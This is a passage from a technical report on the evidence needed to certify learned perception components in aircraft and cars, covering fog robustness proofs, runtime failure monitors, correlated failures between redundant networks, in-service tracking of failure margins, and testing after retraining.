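Suppose the aircraft's camera is 85 m from a sign that has a dark area of brightness 40 and a white bar of brightness 220. The fog also has a brightness of 220. At a visibility of 300 m, *t* is 0.43, so the dark area rises by 103 levels to 143 and the white bar stays at 220. The remaining difference of 77 levels between them may well be enough to recognise the sign. A change of 8 levels in the dark area corresponds to a visibility of about 5.6 km, which is only a light haze.

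Engineers cannot cover fog by certifying changes of up to 103 levels per pixel, because that range also includes a picture in which the dark area is 90 levels brighter and the white bar 90 levels darker, which makes the whole sign a uniform grey. No network could be expected to find the sign in that picture. Any pixel limit small enough to prove is therefore too small to cover fog.

A better set contains only the pictures that fog can produce. In the formula, these differ only in visibility. A verifier can divide the range of visibilities into short intervals, much as it divides the inputs of a collision-avoidance network, and try to prove that the component answers correctly throughout each one. If the ODD requires the component to work down to a visibility of 300 m, and the proof for a picture holds down to 250 m, the margin for that picture is 50 m of visibility.

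Elboher and colleagues used a verifier in this way for changes in brightness and contrast, which the Airbus taxiing network withstood better than noise.

Changes in brightness and contrast are relatively easy to describe mathematically because one simple formula applies to every pixel. Describing fog also requires the distance to each object in the picture. Glare depends on the lens and the position of the sun, and dirt can have any shape.

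Where no simple formula exists, a second network can generate the images. One set of problems in the competition described by Ladner and colleagues includes a network that takes a chosen distance and a few numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. This network and the one that evaluates the images are joined into a single network with five inputs, as few as in collision avoidance, although the largest version has 68 million parameters. A verifier can then work with a range of distances instead of a range of pixel values. The proof holds only for images that the generator can produce, so if the generator cannot produce glare, the proof does not cover images with glare.

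## Can the rest of the system make up for what the data cannot show?

Tests and proofs both leave some inputs uncovered, so designers also change the system around the learned component to make its failures less harmful. They can add a monitor that recognises likely failures, add a second channel that does the same job, or keep the system out of conditions the component handles badly. Each of these measures allows the network a higher error rate, but each needs its own evidence.

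### What a monitor saves

If the component fails in 1 of every 1,000 encounters and a monitor catches 90 per cent of these failures in time for the crew to take over, 1 encounter in 10,000 ends in an undetected failure. The limit for the aircraft braking system is 2 in 10,000, so such a monitor would allow the component to fail in 2 of every 1,000 encounters. Under the binomial model, the tolerated miss rate would rise from 0.124 to about 0.18 per image, and the component would need 1,500 failure-free test encounters instead of 15,000.

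Testing the monitor can cancel out this saving. By the rule of three, testers need about 30 failures of the component, all of them caught, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses at most 10 per cent. A component that fails in 2 of every 1,000 encounters takes 15,000 encounters to produce 30 failures, which is as many as testing the limit directly would take. The monitor therefore reduces testing only if the team can produce failures faster, for instance by seeking out glare, and if those failures resemble the ones in service.

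Catching a failure also helps only if the system has something safe to do next. Pilots can look for signs themselves once they know the warning is unavailable. A driverless car has to slow down or stop, which can be dangerous on a motorway.

### When two channels fail together

A second channel could be another network that looks for the same signs. If each channel fails with probability *p*, and the system fails only when both do, the probability of a system failure is

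$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where ρ is the correlation between the failures. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For two channels that each fail in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, the formula gives the following rates.

| Correlation | Both channels fail in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 encounter in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 1,700 |
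| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving* (2021), Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. Using two different network designs made almost no difference. Separate training data lowered the correlation from about 0.71 to 0.58 for letters, and a training penalty reduced the average correlation to zero, but both methods made the networks less accurate.

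Even if two channels are independent, proving it takes a lot of data. Two independent channels that each fail in 1.4 per cent of encounters would together meet the braking system's limit, and each would need only about 260 failure-free test encounters. But a correlation of 0.014 between their failures would double the joint failure rate. By the method of Gottschalk and colleagues, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the correlation is below 0.014 takes about 13,500 encounters, even if the true correlation is zero.

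### How much real networks overlap

Studies of more capable networks also find shared failures. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compares ten network designs on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths for each pixel. When at least one network misclassified a pixel, seven or more did so in 30 per cent of cases. In one run, all ten misclassified the same 1,779 pixels.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, examined networks that outline structures such as polyps and brain tumours in medical images. They built these from publicly available pretrained networks and counted roughly the worst third of all results as failures. The failures were so correlated that four different networks were equivalent to only 1.56 to 2.92 independent ones, depending on the task. Networks that shared a pretrained part, or came from the same release, had the most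 similar results. Rare failures might be correlated more or less strongly than these common ones, but two suppliers who start from the same pretrained network can't assume that their networks fail independently.

Different sensors should help more, because a camera and a laser scanner (lidar) have different weaknesses. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same driving scenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 objects. The next table is based on its counts.

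| Distance | Missed by lidar | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured | Share of lidar's misses that the camera found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 67% |
| 10–30 m | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% | 36% |
| 30–50 m | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% | 18% |
| Over 50 m | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% | 6% |

The camera detects two thirds of the nearby objects that the lidar misses but almost none of those beyond 50 m, where the car would have the most time to react. The miss rates are high because they are measured on single frames, include partly hidden objects and count a badly placed box as a miss. A stronger pair of detectors would lower them. Cao and colleagues found that the totals change with the choice of detector, while the pattern across types of object stays the same. They did not examine weather or light, so their results don't show how often fog causes both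 sensors to miss an object.

### Outside the domain, or unlike the training data

A monitor can check an input for two problems. First, the input may lie outside the ODD, such as a picture taken in snow when the ODD excludes snow. The designers set this limit in advance, so ordinary software can check it if instruments measure the relevant quantity. Second, the input may lie inside the ODD but differ from the training data, such as a picture of an unusual make of sign. Engineers call such inputs out-of-distribution. Nobody has listed these differences, so the monitor has to learn from the training data what normal pictures look like.

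*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes three monitors for a runway detector, one of each kind. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the limits for a landing approach. The second checks whether the picture's brightness, colour saturation and two measures of detail are typical of the training data. The third compares the network's internal signals with those that accompanied correct detections in training. The paper tests all three on 2,212 synthetic pictures and reports the results as shares of all pictures, which the table converts to rates.

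| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Error rate in accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Outside the ODD | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Unlike the training data | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Unusual internal signals | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The first two monitors are hardly better at finding errors than random rejection would be. This standard is harsh for the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce limits whether or not the network is right. Together, the three monitors catch about half the errors, but they reject so many correct answers that the pictures they accept are only slightly safer than before. If a monitor wrongly rejected 39 per cent of encounters in the braking system, the crew would lose the warning at least once on 63 per cent of flights. Dario and colleagues conclude that such availability is too low for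 safety-critical use.

They also degraded the pictures artificially. In the heaviest fog, the second monitor caught 96 per cent of errors, but it also rejected 94 per cent of correct answers. With medium frosted blur, the detector's error rate almost doubled, to 39 per cent, and the monitor caught only 16 per cent of the errors. How unusual a picture looks is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the network will misread it.

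On familiar pictures, a monitor trained on the detector's own failures can predict them much better than standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict when a common detector, YOLOv8, had missed a person. It compares the detector's internal signals with those of a general-purpose vision network. Given one picture with a missed person and one without, it ranked the first as riskier 93 per cent of the time. Three standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did so 53 to 54 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

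With the alarm threshold set to reject 5 per cent of safe pictures, the detector found 84.5 per cent of the people in the accepted pictures, compared with 64.3 per cent without the monitor. The monitor helped less on unfamiliar pictures, such as cartoons, paintings and scenes in bad weather, where the detector performed worse. The same threshold raised the share found in those pictures only from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. The paper's conclusion gives 85 per cent for both kinds of picture, which contradicts its results.

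Methods for screening inputs can accept even obviously foreign objects. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), a study of industrial images, one method that accepted 95 per cent of normal inputs also accepted 58 per cent of cigarette butts and 91 per cent of wood pellets.

The National Academies committee explains that a network learns to represent only the features its training task requires. If all the training signs came from one maker, the task did not require the network to distinguish makes. A sign from a new maker may then produce the same internal signals as the old ones, in which case a monitor that uses those signals can't detect the difference.

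Testing such a monitor requires novel inputs, but developers who collect one will usually want to train on it, and then it is no longer novel. The committee suggests withholding some known novelties from training and measuring how many the monitor detects. The result applies to future novelties only if the withheld ones are representative of them, and nobody can check that before the system enters service.

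### Leaving out the worst conditions

Narrowing the ODD can reduce the amount of data needed by more than a failure monitor can, because testers can seek out a named condition. In the earlier example, a difficult class that made up 1 per cent of encounters caused 19 times as many failures as the limit allows. If the system always switched itself off in that class and alerted the crew, the failure rate would drop to about 1 in 2 million.

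The system has to recognise the class, though. If it overlooked 5 per cent of the difficult encounters, those alone would use up nearly the whole limit of 2 in 10,000. By the rule of three, testers can show that it overlooks fewer than 5 per cent if it recognises all of about 60 difficult encounters. This is feasible if the class has a measurable boundary, such as the height of the sun. If another network has to recognise the class from pictures, that network will make mistakes too.

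In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) define measurable limits of this kind for a car that parks itself. They derive the relevant conditions from a hazard analysis and grade each one. For example, they grade fog by visibility in metres. In service, the car feeds its measurements into a probabilistic model that estimates how reliable the detector currently is.

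They also let an algorithm refine the limits from simulated drives. People have to check the result, because some of the published rules conflict. For some combinations of light and visibility, one rule excludes all speeds above about 44 km/h, while another allows speeds above 57 km/h if there is little rain.

### Tracking the margin in service

The overall failure rate can change in service even if the network stays the same, because both the share of encounters in each condition class of the failure budget and the failure rate within each class can drift. A new winter timetable may bring more encounters at dusk, which changes the shares. New airport lamps or a worn lens may change the failure rate within a class.

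Operators can track the shares from logs of time, place and weather, without labelling any pictures. Tracking failures is harder because the component's own records don't show when it missed a sign. Operators can check its output against a surveyed map of the airport's signs, as in testing.

Suppose a fleet of 100 aircraft makes 600 encounters a day. If the component failed in 2 of every 10,000 encounters, which is the limit, it would fail about once every eight days, so counting failures is a slow way to notice a change. Misses in single images give an earlier warning. Even if the results within an encounter have a correlation of 0.5, a week's images are equivalent to about 7,750 independent ones. At a measured miss rate of 0.08, the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 0.085, which leaves a margin of 0.039 below the tolerated rate of 0.124. If the measured rate rises to 0.10,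 the margin shrinks to 0.018. The operator can plot the margin every week and investigate a fall long before it reaches zero.

Each condition class also needs its own rule. Strong glare occurs in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, or about 18 a month for this fleet, and the budget allows a failure in 1 of every 100 of these encounters. A component that just met this limit would have only a 1.4 per cent chance of failing twice or more in a month. Two failures in a month are therefore a reasonable trigger for switching the system off in glare until engineers find the cause. With monthly checks, such a component would still trigger the rule by chance in about 15 per cent of years.

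Some restrictions can't wait for a monthly count. A system should withdraw at once when a measured condition leaves the operational design domain, and a single unexplained failure can justify restricting the whole fleet if a repeat could kill someone.

Field data can also strengthen the original evidence. If the component passes 15,000 test encounters without a failure and then fails once in 45,000 encounters in service, the upper bound on its failure rate falls from 2 to about 0.8 in 10,000. This assumes that the operator detects every failure and that conditions have stayed similar. If conditions change, earlier successes can hide a new problem, so the operator should also calculate the bound from recent encounters alone.

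### Evidence after retraining

Field data reveal weaknesses that developers will want to correct by retraining. The National Academies committee considers this loop of detecting novelties, collecting data and retraining to be essential for systems that operate in an open world. But retraining produces a different network from the one tested earlier.

Developers can reuse part of the old evidence by comparing the two versions:

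$$P(\text{new fails}) \le P(\text{old fails}) + P(\text{new fails and old succeeds})$$

They run both versions on, say, 30,000 recorded encounters, and people check only those where the results differ, perhaps a few dozen. If the new version never fails where the old one succeeded, the rate of such failures is at most 1 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. Adding the bound of 0.8 in 10,000 from the field data gives 1.8 in 10,000, which is still within the limit, although the confidence in this total is only guaranteed to be at least 90 per cent.

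The recordings must represent current use and, like any test set, exclude any used for retraining. The team therefore has to collect separate examples of the failures that prompted the retraining. A monitor that reads the network's internal signals also needs new calibration and testing, because retraining changes those signals. Replaying recordings can't reveal faults that depend on how the vehicle acts on the retrained network's outputs, such as the one that made Waymo's cars drive past stopped school buses.

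### What regulators require

European aviation rules already require companies that hold a design approval to collect and investigate reports of failures, whatever the technology. These companies must also get approval for changes to the design, including new software and therefore a retrained network. In a non-binding concept paper, EASA also asks applicants to monitor whether the inputs to learned components stay within the ODD and to record data in service for a continuing safety assessment.

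For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers monitoring after release. United Nations Regulation No. 156, which applies in the European Union and many other countries, requires that before each software update, manufacturers assess whether it affects approved systems. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and generally need no federal approval for an update, so NHTSA usually intervenes only after a defect has appeared. None of these rules specifies how much new test data a retrained network needs.
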